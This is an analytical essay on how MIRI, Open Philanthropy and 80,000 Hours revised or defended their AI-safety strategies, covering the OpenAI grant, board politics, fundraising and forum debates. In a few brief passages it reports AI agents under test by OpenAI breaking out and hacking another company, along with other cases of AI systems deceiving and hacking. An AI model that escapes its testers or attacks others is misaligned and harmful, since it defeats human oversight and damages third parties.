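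MIRI called this "parting ways", but one of the researchers, abramdemski (2024), wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He had been out of a job for over a month and had not yet found funding. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year on the discussions that led to the decision, and later on applying for grants and jobs. He planned to continue the same research and invited readers to fund it through Patreon.

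Demski was also tired of secrecy. There had always been an idea at MIRI that "something would happen" if someone discovered something good enough, but he had never been clear what. He thought that working in private had slowed the research by cutting off feedback, whereas Soares had argued in 2018 that privacy helped people think. Demski had just lost his job, which may have affected his view, but he had worked under the policy and could compare its intended benefits with its results.

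The announcement puzzled some readers. One said that a pause is only useful if somebody uses the time, and asked why MIRI wouldn't support the research that a pause was for. A MIRI employee replied that the leaders didn't have enough hope in this research to keep supporting it, but that MIRI still sponsored some other alignment work. The employee personally thought it was good that the research existed. Another reader had drafted an open letter against the split, but decided after talking to the team that the researchers would be better off somewhere that believed in their work.

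### What commenters doubted

Many of the first comments on the January update were warm. One EA Forum user admired the humility it must have taken for such a prestigious research group to put research second. Another had been hoping for the change for some time.

Even this second supporter wondered whether people hired for technical skill could do policy work, and others raised similar doubts. One asked why an organization that needed to convince decision-makers published its main views on LessWrong rather than in academic journals. Someone replied that journals are far too slow for a real-time debate. A critic answered that MIRI had held these views for decades, so speed could hardly be the reason. MIRI replied that it was building up its media work and had been discussing more traditional venues.

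MIRI has since produced the kind of work these critics wanted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on the governance team, proposes terms for a treaty that would stop dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe AI systems. The team also took part in working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI. This work is decent evidence that a research group can learn to write policy, but not that governments will adopt it.

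A harsher critic on the EA Forum thought MIRI would probably fail in politics "but succeed at dissuading people from doing technical research". A LessWrong user believed MIRI had already dissuaded people, and that its "giving up" had severely demoralized young people who might have solved the problem.

The best argument for this worry came from a LessWrong commenter who thought alignment could be solved within ten years. The commenter estimated that only about ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to the problem, and that many of them shared the same background assumptions, so their failure was little evidence that others would fail. Similarly, physicists in the late 1800s spent decades searching for the ether, the medium they thought light must travel through, because nearly all of them assumed absolute rest existed. Progress looked impossible until Einstein dropped that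 assumption, and then it came very quickly. The commenter wanted more people with different assumptions to try, and feared that widespread hopelessness would discourage them.

How much this discouragement matters depends on whether alignment can be solved in time, which MIRI and its critics dispute. If it can't, a discouraged researcher is a small loss, and perhaps a gain if that person goes into policy. But if a new idea could still solve it, losing even two or three original thinkers would be serious in a field with so few. One person replied that people should do what they believe will work and shouldn't nudge others into trying something they think is hopeless. That person also found MIRI's decision demoralizing, but planned to keep working anyway. Neither side had a count of people who had quit or stayed away. "Death with Dignity", which was much gloomier, had drawn at least two readers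 into alignment research, so it is unclear even whether such pessimism shrinks or grows the field.

Other commenters worried about overconfidence. One, who had been arguing with MIRI since 2011, thought it used to be too sure that it could solve alignment quickly and was now too sure that nobody could. This commenter put the chance of doom from failed alignment at about 50%, which seemed more than enough to justify a pause, so MIRI could have demanded one with a weaker claim. The commenter feared that if MIRI campaigned on near-certainty and turned out to be wrong, everyone else who wanted a pause would be embarrassed too. A related warning was that a few years of apparent progress on alignment could ruin MIRI's credibility on every other danger. Another user accepted that consequence, arguing that if MIRI was wrong about alignment, people *should* trust it less and listen more to whoever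 had been right.

A few people questioned MIRI's honesty rather than its judgement. One EA Forum user called its earlier message "deceptively dignified", and someone replied that every part of that summary seemed misleading or inaccurate. In a later reply, someone conceded that "Death with Dignity" had been needlessly confusing but denied that this made it dishonest. That distinction is fair, but readers who were confused may not be inclined to make it.

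### Who would pay for it?

At the end of 2024, MIRI told supporters it had dropped a fundraiser planned for that year because low spending and a good stock market had left it with ample reserves. It was still unsure whether its old donors would back the new strategy.

One reader found it odd that the post had so little detail on what MIRI had done that year, and asked why donors should choose it over other groups. A member of the communications team called the question fair, explaining that the year had mostly gone into hiring and preparing projects and that donors could reasonably wait for a proper appeal.

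| Year | Spending | Reserves at year's end | Income MIRI reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $7.7 million (highest since 2019) | | "Major support" in 2020 and 2021 |
| 2022 | $5.4 million (lowest since 2019) | | |
| 2024 | $5.6 million (projected) | $16 million | |
| 2025 | $7.1 million | $10 million before the fundraiser | $3.4 million from the fundraiser, including matching money |
| 2026 | $8 million (planned) | | $12.9 million from two donors |

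In December 2025, MIRI appealed for $6 million. It sought $4.4 million from donors, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, would match the first $1.6 million. Donors gave $1.8 million, more than two-thirds of it on or after Christmas Day. With the match, MIRI raised $3.4 million, 57% of its target. MIRI nevertheless called it the strongest fundraising result in its history.

In January, an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to make up the shortfall, and Moskovitz's $10 million followed. MIRI's reserves roughly tripled. These two gifts gave it the means to grow, whereas the donations from old and new supporters who answered the appeal would have kept it going at about its existing size for a few more months.

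On the EA Forum, a reader of the appeal asked for a list of MIRI's recent projects and what each had cost. A MIRI employee answered that the organization wanted donors who would back many strange experiments, most of which would fail, and that donors who preferred to buy a known product should give it less money. When the reader asked which past projects had succeeded, the employee named the book and the Agent Foundations research, whose team MIRI had let go eighteen months earlier. The employee thought a big research push around 2020 had been the right bet but said it had resulted in "(essentially) nothing". The employee couldn't offer much help in judging future projects, because MIRI meant to try things it had never done.

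These answers are frank, but they give a donor very little basis for deciding whether to give. The reader pointed out that other charities also change strategy and still have to explain why their next project deserves funding.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The book that Duleba had planned came out on 16 September 2025. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares argued that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. It became a New York Times bestseller. MIRI spent far more on producing and promoting it than the book earned, but MIRI had wanted attention rather than income.

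*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* drew praise from people with little else in common, including Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon, Yoshua Bengio, a retired three-star general and the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke. In an anniversary post with the same title, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026) recall that Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy of the book in Congress in January 2026. Yudkowsky acknowledged that its tone might put off some readers. "Will some people be turned off? Maybe," he told Reed Albergotti (2025) in an interview for *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*.

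Several reviewers brought up Yudkowsky's past statements. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) noted that he had once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but added that someone can be overconfident, inconsistent and a habitual prophet of doom and "still be right". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Jakub Kraus's 2025 review for the national-security site Lawfare, opened with "Death with Dignity", a post Yudkowsky had written for LessWrong users. The review used that post to introduce him to the policy readers MIRI wanted to win over.

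The criticism most relevant to MIRI's record of changing course came from Clara Collier, who wrote in her Asterisk Magazine review of the book that Yudkowsky and Soares were "persistently unable to update their priors". In 2008, Yudkowsky imagined that programmers would write AI by hand, and he doubted that neural networks would achieve much. He was wrong about that, as he has admitted. Yet he and Soares drew the same conclusions about neural networks that he used to draw about hand-written programs. Collier thought the difference might matter a great deal, since today's systems learn from human writing and may absorb human values from it.

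A MIRI employee replied on the EA Forum that the argument had never depended on the type of AI. It is hard to predict which moves a strong chess program will make but easy to predict that it will win. Likewise, Yudkowsky could be wrong about how engineers would build a superintelligence and right about what would happen next. If anything, the employee thought, neural networks made the danger worse, because nobody designs their inner workings. This defense is coherent, but if wrong predictions about the path to superintelligence don't count against the argument, correct ones shouldn't count for it, and the employee also cited recent cases of AI systems deceiving and hacking as confirmation. Staff at Mechanize, an AI company, called the case for doom unfalsifiable in an essay that a LessWrong user reposted as *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. They also treated the book as the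 nearest thing to a standard statement of that case, which is roughly the status MIRI had hoped for.

Since about 2003, MIRI has changed its plan several times but has hardly changed its diagnosis of the problem. Admirers can see a group that drops whatever doesn't work, while Collier sees people who never revise their most important belief. An admission that a research project failed can't show which view is right, because the failure fit what MIRI already believed about how hard the problem is.

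### Late 2026

MIRI still wants a halt, and now asks website visitors to press their representatives for an urgent international pause on frontier AI and to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 others do the same. The marchers would call for a treaty banning superintelligence, according to *March to Stop Superintelligence* on the book's website. In 2024, Duleba had ruled out investing in protests because they didn't suit MIRI's strengths. According to its list of updates, MIRI has also added a news service called AI StopWatch and a series of policy memos, including one on China's willingness to negotiate.

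Soares has become a public face of MIRI alongside Yudkowsky, as Duleba hoped somebody would. Press coverage doesn't always focus on MIRI's argument. For example, IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* (2026) led with Soares's retirement savings.

In November 2026, MIRI launched an advertising campaign, *Do not accept*, built around a list of terms that AI companies have supposedly signed everyone up for. One term is that the companies keep breaking their safety promises, and the first example is Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause. MIRI treats this reversal as a reason for distrust. MIRI had changed its own strategy too, but its criticism isn't obviously hypocritical, because Anthropic dropped a promise rather than just a plan.

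In *rcc's Shortform*, the LessWrong user rcc (2026) liked the idea of a campaign but doubted that its film, meant for cinemas and the web, would convince newcomers. According to rcc, the film stirs up feeling about human extinction, which most people already agree is bad, without explaining why superintelligence would cause it. Another user thought the film was fine because plenty of people already distrust AI companies. Duleba had argued that only real understanding would produce strong enough laws, and a short film has little room to build that understanding. The film may be most useful for sending people to the website, which explains the reasons.

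### How much of this did the reversal cause?

Without the turn to public communication, MIRI's new teams would not have produced the draft treaty or the advertising campaign, and the book might not have existed either. The new strategy deserves less credit for the growth in public concern, because by Bourgon's account much of that growth came first and helped persuade MIRI to change. Yudkowsky's TIME article contributed to public concern, but he published it ten months before MIRI announced the strategy.

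The introduction to *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, a 2026 interview with Soares, describes how the public worried about extinction in 2023 and then moved on to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. If that is accurate, public concern had eased during some of MIRI's busiest years of campaigning. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out and hacked another company. MIRI put that attack at the top of its *Do not accept* list.

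In June 2024, a LessWrong user expected MIRI to get its halt only if an alarming incident first convinced a great many people, and doubted that MIRI's advocacy would have made much difference in that case. Bourgon had already given a partial answer. He wanted to lay the groundwork early so that governments would have something to build on if a disaster short of extinction frightened them. On this view, the draft treaty matters more than how many people have heard of MIRI. By December 2025, MIRI could report that officials and think tanks found its governance team's papers useful, but not that any government had taken up the plan. Outsiders can't check the whole record, because MIRI left some of its 2024 work out of its own account on the grounds that it "requires discretion".

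Other groups were also pushing for a ban on superintelligence. ControlAI, a campaign group, has briefed more than 300 lawmakers in four countries since November 2024, and over 100 British lawmakers support its campaign. Its founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), called for a ban in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, which TIME published three and a half years after Yudkowsky's article. A legislator who favors a ban today may have got the idea from MIRI, ControlAI or the news.

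MIRI's influence is more plausible within the AI safety community. In November 2026, the bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz argued about whether people should simply stop working on AI and raise the alarm, but both supported campaigning for a global pause, according to Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026). MIRI itself had put little hope in an international halt until 2023.

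MIRI's admission that its research had failed was separate from its turn to public work, since it could have hired the same people and published the same book without the admission. EA Forum users praised the admission for its humility, but most of them needed no persuading about AI risk. It could also help persuade strangers, since people who spent twenty years on a problem and failed can speak more credibly about its difficulty than people who never tried. But MIRI's 2025 appeal described its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 as research on building such AI safely. That omits the first few years, when MIRI was trying to build it as fast as possible, as Bourgon had plainly acknowledged in January 2024. One LessWrong user suspected that MIRI's advocacy would be more credible if it emphasized that history.

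## Did Open Philanthropy change its mind about its grant to OpenAI?

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have said publicly that its 2017 grant to OpenAI was a mistake. Its former director and the donor who funded the grant have both defended it. Many people in AI safety have since lost trust in OpenAI, and some of them want to know what Open Philanthropy got for its $30 million.

### What the grant was for

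In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended granting OpenAI, then a young nonprofit, $10 million a year for three years. As part of the deal, Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, describes the grant in the same terms.

OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the partnership in response. Open Philanthropy thought general support for OpenAI would probably do some good by itself, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership".

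Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to one of the few organizations in industry that were openly trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fit this description best, and that if such AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that only studied the risks. Open Philanthropy also doubted that anyone could plan ten years ahead, so it valued a relationship that would help it react to surprises more than any single line of research. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

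The forecast about OpenAI's importance has held up well. By 2026 the company was worth $852 billion, according to KTVU's *Live updates* on Elon Musk's failed lawsuit against it.

In its published reasoning, though, Open Philanthropy never discussed whether its money and reputation might speed up the technology it was worried about. The one disagreement it mentioned was over OpenAI's initial emphasis on distributing AI broadly, which Open Philanthropy thought might reduce the risks or make them worse, but it believed OpenAI had since moved closer to its own view. OpenAI's staff reviewed the write-up before publication, so Open Philanthropy was unlikely to state its worst fears there.

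Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties in two sentences near the end of its write-up and described no steps to keep them from affecting its decision. It also wrote that it had singled out OpenAI and DeepMind largely because of its technical advisers' views, but didn't say whether it meant Amodei and Christiano.

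None of this proves the grant was a favor. Few people took the dangers of advanced AI seriously in 2017, and those who did tended to know one another. But an outsider can't tell how much of Open Philanthropy's confidence in OpenAI's leaders came from investigation and how much from living with their colleagues.

### What became of the seat

Karnofsky stayed on OpenAI's board after the grant money ended. In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, John Loeber finds his name in OpenAI's public filing for 2020 and dates his resignation to the fall of 2021, when Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping to start Anthropic. There was no press release. EA Forum users noticed that his name had disappeared from OpenAI's website and worked out that he had left.

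The Amodeis left OpenAI in late 2020, according to Fortune (2025), so Karnofsky stayed on its board for most of a year after his wife and brother-in-law had gone. Before leaving, Anthropic's future founders asked the board to push out Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, without success, according to a New York Times article that Simon Willison quoted in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*. Karnofsky was a director at the time, with a particular duty to look after safety and governance. He doesn't seem to have given an account of what he did, which would be some of the best evidence of how valuable the seat was.

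OpenAI (2021) announced on 8 September 2021 that Helen Toner had joined its board. She worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, and had previously advised policymakers and grantmakers at Open Philanthropy. OpenAI mentioned her work at Open Philanthropy but did not mention Karnofsky. According to the encyclopedia article *Helen Toner*, Karnofsky had invited her to take his place, and Open Philanthropy had funded the founding of her think tank with a $55 million grant. The seat therefore went to another associate of Open Philanthropy, although the published terms of the 2017 grant did not give Open Philanthropy the right to choose Karnofsky's successor.

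In November 2023, Toner and three other directors fired Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and Toner resigned. She told The Wall Street Journal that the firing was about a lack of trust, not AI safety (Fortune, 2023). In a May 2024 interview, she accused Altman of repeated dishonesty (Hetzner, 2024). Two years later, in testimony for Musk's lawsuit, she said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal.

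If Toner is right, the seat had a basic weakness, because directors can't oversee a product they don't know about. She had been on the board for more than a year when ChatGPT came out. But her account covers only her own time there. OpenAI was much smaller when Karnofsky joined, and a director who visited every week may have known far more about what was going on.

The old ties to Anthropic came up again during the crisis. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the directors who fired Altman, later testified that the board had discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend and that Toner had seemed to him the most supportive. The talks ended quickly over practical obstacles. This is only Sutskever's recollection of a chaotic few days, and Karnofsky had left the board two years earlier. But Toner held the seat that originated with the grant to OpenAI, and on Sutskever's account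 she was willing to consider handing the company to a rival run by Karnofsky's wife and brother-in-law.

Some defenders of the grant think the real mistake was losing the board seat. One LessWrong user thought that $30 million for a seat on the board of what became a leading AI company still didn't look so bad, and was surprised that safety advocates hadn't fought harder to keep it. By this user's count, about half the directors at the start of 2023 cared about AI safety, and a year later none did. The board had spent over a year arguing about who should replace departed members, which left only six people to decide on Altman's future. One or two more allies might have changed the result, but they couldn't have stopped the staff from threatening to leave.

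Another defender pointed out that bettors had thought Altman might well not return. If he had stayed away, few critics would now call the seat useless. This is a good argument against judging the grant only by how the crisis ended. On 18 November 2023, the day after the firing, a commenter on the EA Forum wrote that the grant "still seems like a good bet", but worried that Altman might return and remove the safety-focused directors. Altman returned within days, and Toner left the board.

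### What Open Philanthropy has said since

In 2017, Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews every year and a more thorough one after three years, when it would consider renewing the grant. It would ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, whether OpenAI was still a leading research group, and how far the two still agreed about the risks. It didn't promise to publish the answers, and it appears not to have published a formal retrospective, either as Open Philanthropy or under its new name, Coefficient Giving. It therefore hasn't openly reversed its position, and the existing statements come from individuals in interviews and forum threads.

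Karnofsky gave the fullest answer in January 2023, ten months before the board crisis. In *Holden Karnofsky* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about grants that might do harm and mentioned OpenAI. Karnofsky didn't agree that the grant was "net negative", but added "I don't know". He accepted that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare and called this a bad thing. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He also separated the grant from the company's record, since much of the point had been "getting to be part of their early decision making".

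Karnofsky's overall verdict on the grant is unclear. Patel's published transcript quotes him as saying that he doesn't "look back on" it as "one of the better grants we've made, not one of the worse ones", which doesn't make sense as written. The "don't" may be a transcription error, in which case he called it one of the better grants, or he may have meant that it was neither among the best nor among the worst. One EA Forum reader concluded that he was "very, very uncertain". The first reading fits better with the rest of his answer, but on either reading he was defending the grant. He then admitted that many things Open Philanthropy had done hadn't worked out, but he was speaking about its grantmaking in general and didn't say this of the OpenAI grant.

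Dustin Moskovitz explained and defended the grant on the EA Forum sometime between February 2023 and April 2024, when a user asked how Open Philanthropy had used its board seat. (The forum now shows his replies as anonymous, but a mirror of the site shows his name.) He wrote that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. Moskovitz had reread messages from the period and discussed the matter with Karnofsky, so his replies are the closest thing to a public review. His first reply scored 85 points and the question scored 52, though readers may have upvoted the reply just because he answered.

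In the same thread, another user remembered an Open Philanthropy researcher saying that the seat had led to positive changes and that the grant didn't look like a bad decision in hindsight. The researcher reportedly couldn't describe the changes because of a non-disclosure agreement. This defence is secondhand, so it is weak evidence.

None of these statements amounts to partial regret, let alone a retraction. By contrast, Alexander Berger, who succeeded Karnofsky as head of Open Philanthropy, has said that he regrets a grant that paid for Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford used for conferences.

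The organization's later giving is also a poor guide to what it thinks of the OpenAI grant. Coefficient Giving now funds Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into another company in 2026. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Open Philanthropy was already funding independent research groups in 2017, so its support for Redwood doesn't necessarily mark a shift from influencing OpenAI from the inside to checking it from the outside. A funder can also pay for outside scrutiny without thinking it was wrong to want a seat on the board.

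### Did OpenAI need the money?

Critics say the grant gave money to a future AI giant when it was still small. Moskovitz thought this rested on a misunderstanding. He put the chance that OpenAI would never have started without the grant at "effectively 0%", which must be right, since OpenAI had been running for more than a year when it received the grant. In his view, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner and moved up its next fundraising and the creation of its for-profit company, both of which happened in 2019. Its original backers, who had pledged up to $1 billion, might also have given more. He hoped the grant had slowed AI down and was "quite skeptical of the view that we added to it".

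The grant looks very large or very small depending on what one compares it with.

| Comparison | Amount | The grant's relative size |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's spending in 2017 | about $32 million | one year's $10 million was 32% |
| Musk's early funding | $38 million | 79% |
| Original backers' pledges | up to $1 billion | 3% |
| Microsoft's 2019 investment | $1 billion | 3% |
| OpenAI's value in 2026 | $852 billion | 0.004% |

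The figure for 2017 spending comes from a LessWrong critic, who noted that OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing that year, a quarter of its expenses. The $38 million figure for Musk comes from KTVU. The first two rows are the best evidence of the grant's effect, because they show what OpenAI actually spent and received in its early years. By that measure, Open Philanthropy was a major funder. The pledges matter only if OpenAI could have collected on them, and Musk, the best-known backer, had given $38 million before he left.

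A forum user who disagreed with Moskovitz compared cutting-edge AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough impressive enough to attract a huge investment. The chance of at least one breakthrough from *n* draws is 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. If OpenAI had only Musk's $38 million to spend, its chance would be about 32%, and the $30 million grant would raise it to about 50%. If it could collect the full $1 billion, success would already be almost certain, and the grant would add about a thousandth of a percentage point.

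The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the argument depends on how easily OpenAI could have found the money elsewhere. Moskovitz rejected the analogy altogether. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI research company, and watched it raise several rounds of funding, which took some smaller successes along the way and an investor who was excited by the story. OpenAI had famous founders and would have needed to raise only another $30 million, at any valuation, to keep going.

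He is probably right that OpenAI would have survived without the grant, but the critics' better argument is that it might have moved a little more slowly. One of them suggested that it would have had less money or had to accept worse terms from investors. The same critic wondered why OpenAI would give up a board seat if it had cheaper ways to raise money. Moskovitz answered that young organizations routinely offer seats to big backers, and that Altman's attitude had been closer to "we'd love to have you. no worries if not."

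That answer slightly weakens the defence. If OpenAI was happy to have Karnofsky and didn't much need the money, Open Philanthropy could perhaps have got the seat for less, and OpenAI had less reason to listen to him. Both problems go away if Karnofsky's influence came from being useful and well liked, but then his advice was the important part, and $30 million was a lot to pay for the seat.

The critics suggested other uses for the $30 million, which would have paid for an organization of MIRI's size for about ten years at MIRI's 2017 budget, or about four years at its 2020 budget.

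### Talent and standing

Money may have been the least of what OpenAI gained from the grant. One LessWrong user argued that Open Philanthropy's support gave OpenAI moral legitimacy among effective altruists, who might otherwise have decided that racing to build advanced AI was wrong. OpenAI got recruits, and an influential group of potential critics stayed mostly quiet. The user suspected that Altman had planned this, and that he moved against the safety-minded directors once he no longer needed effective altruists' support.

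The claim about legitimacy is more convincing than the claim about Altman. Another user noted that he was only co-chair of the board in 2017 and became chief executive two years later. A third user thought it naive to treat him as uniquely scheming. The grant could have improved OpenAI's reputation without anyone having planned that.

An EA Forum commenter guessed that people motivated by effective altruism who went to work at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by between six months and three years. The commenter considered this far more important than the money, but thought that most of these people would have worked there without the grant. If the grant was responsible for a twentieth of the effect, it sped up AI by between nine days and eight weeks. Nobody has measured the total effect or the grant's share of it, so the calculation mainly shows that recruitment could have mattered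 more than anything the $30 million bought. It would also be hard to separate Open Philanthropy's influence from that of 80,000 Hours, which was sending people to OpenAI too.

The grant's defenders pointed to the benefits of having safety advocates inside OpenAI. One forum user called the grant quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had ever made, largely because the board seat made it easier to get OpenAI to take alignment seriously. Another supposed that it had made the AI race 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, which would be an "amazingly good trade". A critic leaned toward thinking that even a 0.1% speed-up would outweigh a 5% gain in focus, but was so unsure that a decent counterargument could have changed their mind.

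Defenders of the grant could cite one public result, OpenAI's July 2023 promise to devote 20% of its computing power to alignment over four years. A forum user said the grant had paid off. Another replied that the promise covered only a share of what OpenAI had in 2023, while the computing power used to train leading models was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow more than 300-fold in four years, so a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than 0.1% of the 2027 amount. The heads of the team that was supposed to use the computing power left in May 2024. Even apart from its shrinking relative size, the promise is weak evidence of the board seat's value, because Karnofsky had left the board nearly two years before OpenAI made it.

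Moskovitz had a fair point that outsiders can hardly ever tell what a director achieved, since a board member may talk an executive out of a bad plan privately. Confidentiality makes this harder, but it can't explain all of the silence. Karnofsky said in 2022 that he hadn't signed a non-disparagement agreement with OpenAI. Open Philanthropy could also say whether it would make the same grant again, and how it would handle the personal ties, without revealing what happened in board meetings.

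### Who answers for the decision?

After the board crisis, a LessWrong user argued that the grant had been an obvious mistake from the start, because people rarely turn down enormous profits and power, so OpenAI was always likely to put progress ahead of safety. The user added that the people who made the decision had suffered no consequences, and that outsiders with no stake in the matter should re-examine every major decision those people had played a part in.

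One reply was that OpenAI becoming a bad company didn't prove the grant was bad, because Open Philanthropy had been paying for influence over OpenAI, not for faster research. Karnofsky had set out a similar standard in his interview with Patel. He wanted to avoid acting on a theory that "a little bit more homework" would have shown to be wrong, but he accepted that some grants would have bad effects nobody could foresee. By this standard, the critic had to show that the failure was predictable in 2017. Although human greed was certainly predictable, the critic didn't explain how anyone should have known that OpenAI, then a nonprofit, would become one of the world's most valuable companies.

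Another commenter thought the best evidence that the grant was an obvious mistake would be people who had said so at the time. Some LessWrong users did object to the deal before Karnofsky took up his seat. One user mocked them for distrusting his judgement about AI while also not wanting OpenAI to get the money without conditions, and another protested that this was a caricature. But the objections came from a few people on a forum, and Open Philanthropy had consulted OpenAI's leaders, other AI labs and safety organizations before it decided.

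A commenter also objected to the call for consequences, saying that it sounded like scapegoating, and recommended the "blameless postmortem" that Google's engineers write after a system fails. The engineers assume that everyone meant well and look for the causes without accusing anyone, because people who fear punishment hide their mistakes. Someone replied that this works inside a company, where a manager can order an investigation and everyone has to cooperate, but asked who could order one from Karnofsky.

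Moskovitz and Tuna probably could have, since the money was theirs, but Moskovitz was satisfied. When Karnofsky stepped back from running Open Philanthropy in 2023 to work directly on AI safety, Moskovitz praised his "vast amount of domain knowledge". By February 2025 Karnofsky was working on safety planning at Anthropic, and Fortune counted him as one of three close relatives in influential positions there. Christiano has done well too. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit part of OpenAI, has appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security across the company, which gives him something like the role Karnofsky had in 2017.

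Standing by the grant therefore seems to have done little harm to its makers' reputation among the people who fund and hire them. It has done more harm among critics, who had no explanation to examine and became suspicious. Some of that suspicion now extends to the whole effective altruism movement. In November 2026, Connor Williams argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement had grown too close to AI companies. The next large wave of donations may bring it closer still, because much of the money, Stan reports, depends on AI companies selling shares to the public.

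### The changes of mind that Karnofsky did publish

Six months before the grant, Karnofsky had written the kind of admission that critics wanted. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) described three of his old beliefs, what had changed them, and what Open Philanthropy was doing differently as a result. Open Philanthropy filed the essay on its website under "Notable Lessons".

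The first belief was about AI. When Karnofsky came across the alignment problem in 2007, he wondered why so few experts were worried about it. He guessed that they had good reasons and weren't bothering to argue. He thought one reason might be that people could build powerful AI as a tool, which only gives information or advice, rather than as an agent, which acts on its own. That would remove much of the danger.

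Then he got to know AI researchers, saw how they received Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and heard reports from a safety conference in Puerto Rico. He concluded that the experts he had been deferring to didn't exist. The risks mixed technical and social questions that no academic field had taken on, so he could infer very little from the lack of concern.

He had also been wary of some effective altruists, who seemed to reach strange conclusions from simple logic without much investigation. By 2016 he thought they had spotted AI risk early and that their enthusiasm for a cause was a better guide than he had assumed. He now considered them the closest thing Open Philanthropy had to a peer group.

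His third change was more general. He used to distrust any project without feedback loops, in which people try something, see how it goes and adjust. After studying the history of philanthropy, he had found many cases where someone did a great deal of good mainly by thinking carefully. He no longer considered feedback essential, though he still valued it and thought effective altruists gave it too little weight.

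These changes helped turn Karnofsky from a skeptic into an advocate of funding work on AI risk, and led fairly directly to the OpenAI grant. Someone who still insisted on feedback loops would have struggled to approve $30 million for a relationship whose benefits might never be visible. Karnofsky wrote that he wasn't certain he had been right to change his mind, and that he still sympathized with people who held his former views.

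The 2016 admission was much easier to make. Karnofsky was telling effective altruists, some of his most attentive readers, that they had been right and he had been too cautious. His old views had done no obvious harm, except perhaps to the groups he hadn't funded sooner. The essay also supported what he wanted to do next, whereas expressing regret about the OpenAI grant would have cast doubt on a large decision already made and on the judgement of people close to him.

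Open Philanthropy's approach to giving also makes its grants harder to regret. It practices "hits-based" philanthropy, backing long shots in the expectation that most will fail and a few will succeed enough to make up for them. In 2017 it wrote that it would invest a lot "for a relatively small chance of very large impact". This is a reasonable way to spend a fortune, but hardly any single failure can prove that a grant was a mistake, because the funder can always say it was a good bet that lost.

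The 2016 essay was also about Karnofsky's own thinking, so he didn't need anyone's permission to publish it. A frank account of the grant would involve OpenAI's private business, and he would have a conflict of interest in writing it because he has disclosed a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic through his wife. If he called the grant a mistake, OpenAI's supporters could say he was helping a competitor, and if he praised it, critics could say he was protecting his family's money. Someone at Coefficient Giving who had no part in the decision would be better placed to write the review.

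## How did 80,000 Hours change its advice on jobs at frontier AI companies?

Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI and 80,000 Hours helped it recruit, but only 80,000 Hours has changed its public position. In early 2024, it still told readers that a job at a leading AI company might be the best step for some of them, even if the job was unrelated to safety. By the end of that summer, it advised them to avoid most jobs at these companies, though it continued to recommend those in safety and security.

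### The advice before May 2024

80,000 Hours first reviewed jobs at frontier AI companies in June 2023. Benjamin Hilton wrote the original version of that review, now titled *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023).

The most obvious reason to take such a job was to do safety work where the most capable models are. Employees can study stronger systems and use more computing power than outsiders can. They can also guard against the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system.

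Career capital was a broader reason because it applied to almost any job at the labs. Hilton described the top labs as "high-performing, rapidly growing organisations" where people could learn how to get things done, make impressive connections and earn an excellent credential. A product engineer can gain most of this as easily as a safety researcher can.

Another hope was that safety-minded staff would make a company more careful, and that a careful company would set a standard for others. 80,000 Hours gives this little weight and now tells readers that wanting to influence a company "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join.

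The original review also said that faster progress at the existing companies might keep less cautious ones out of the field. A critic argued that OpenAI's speed in releasing ChatGPT had instead led Google to start new AI projects, copy OpenAI and compete with it.

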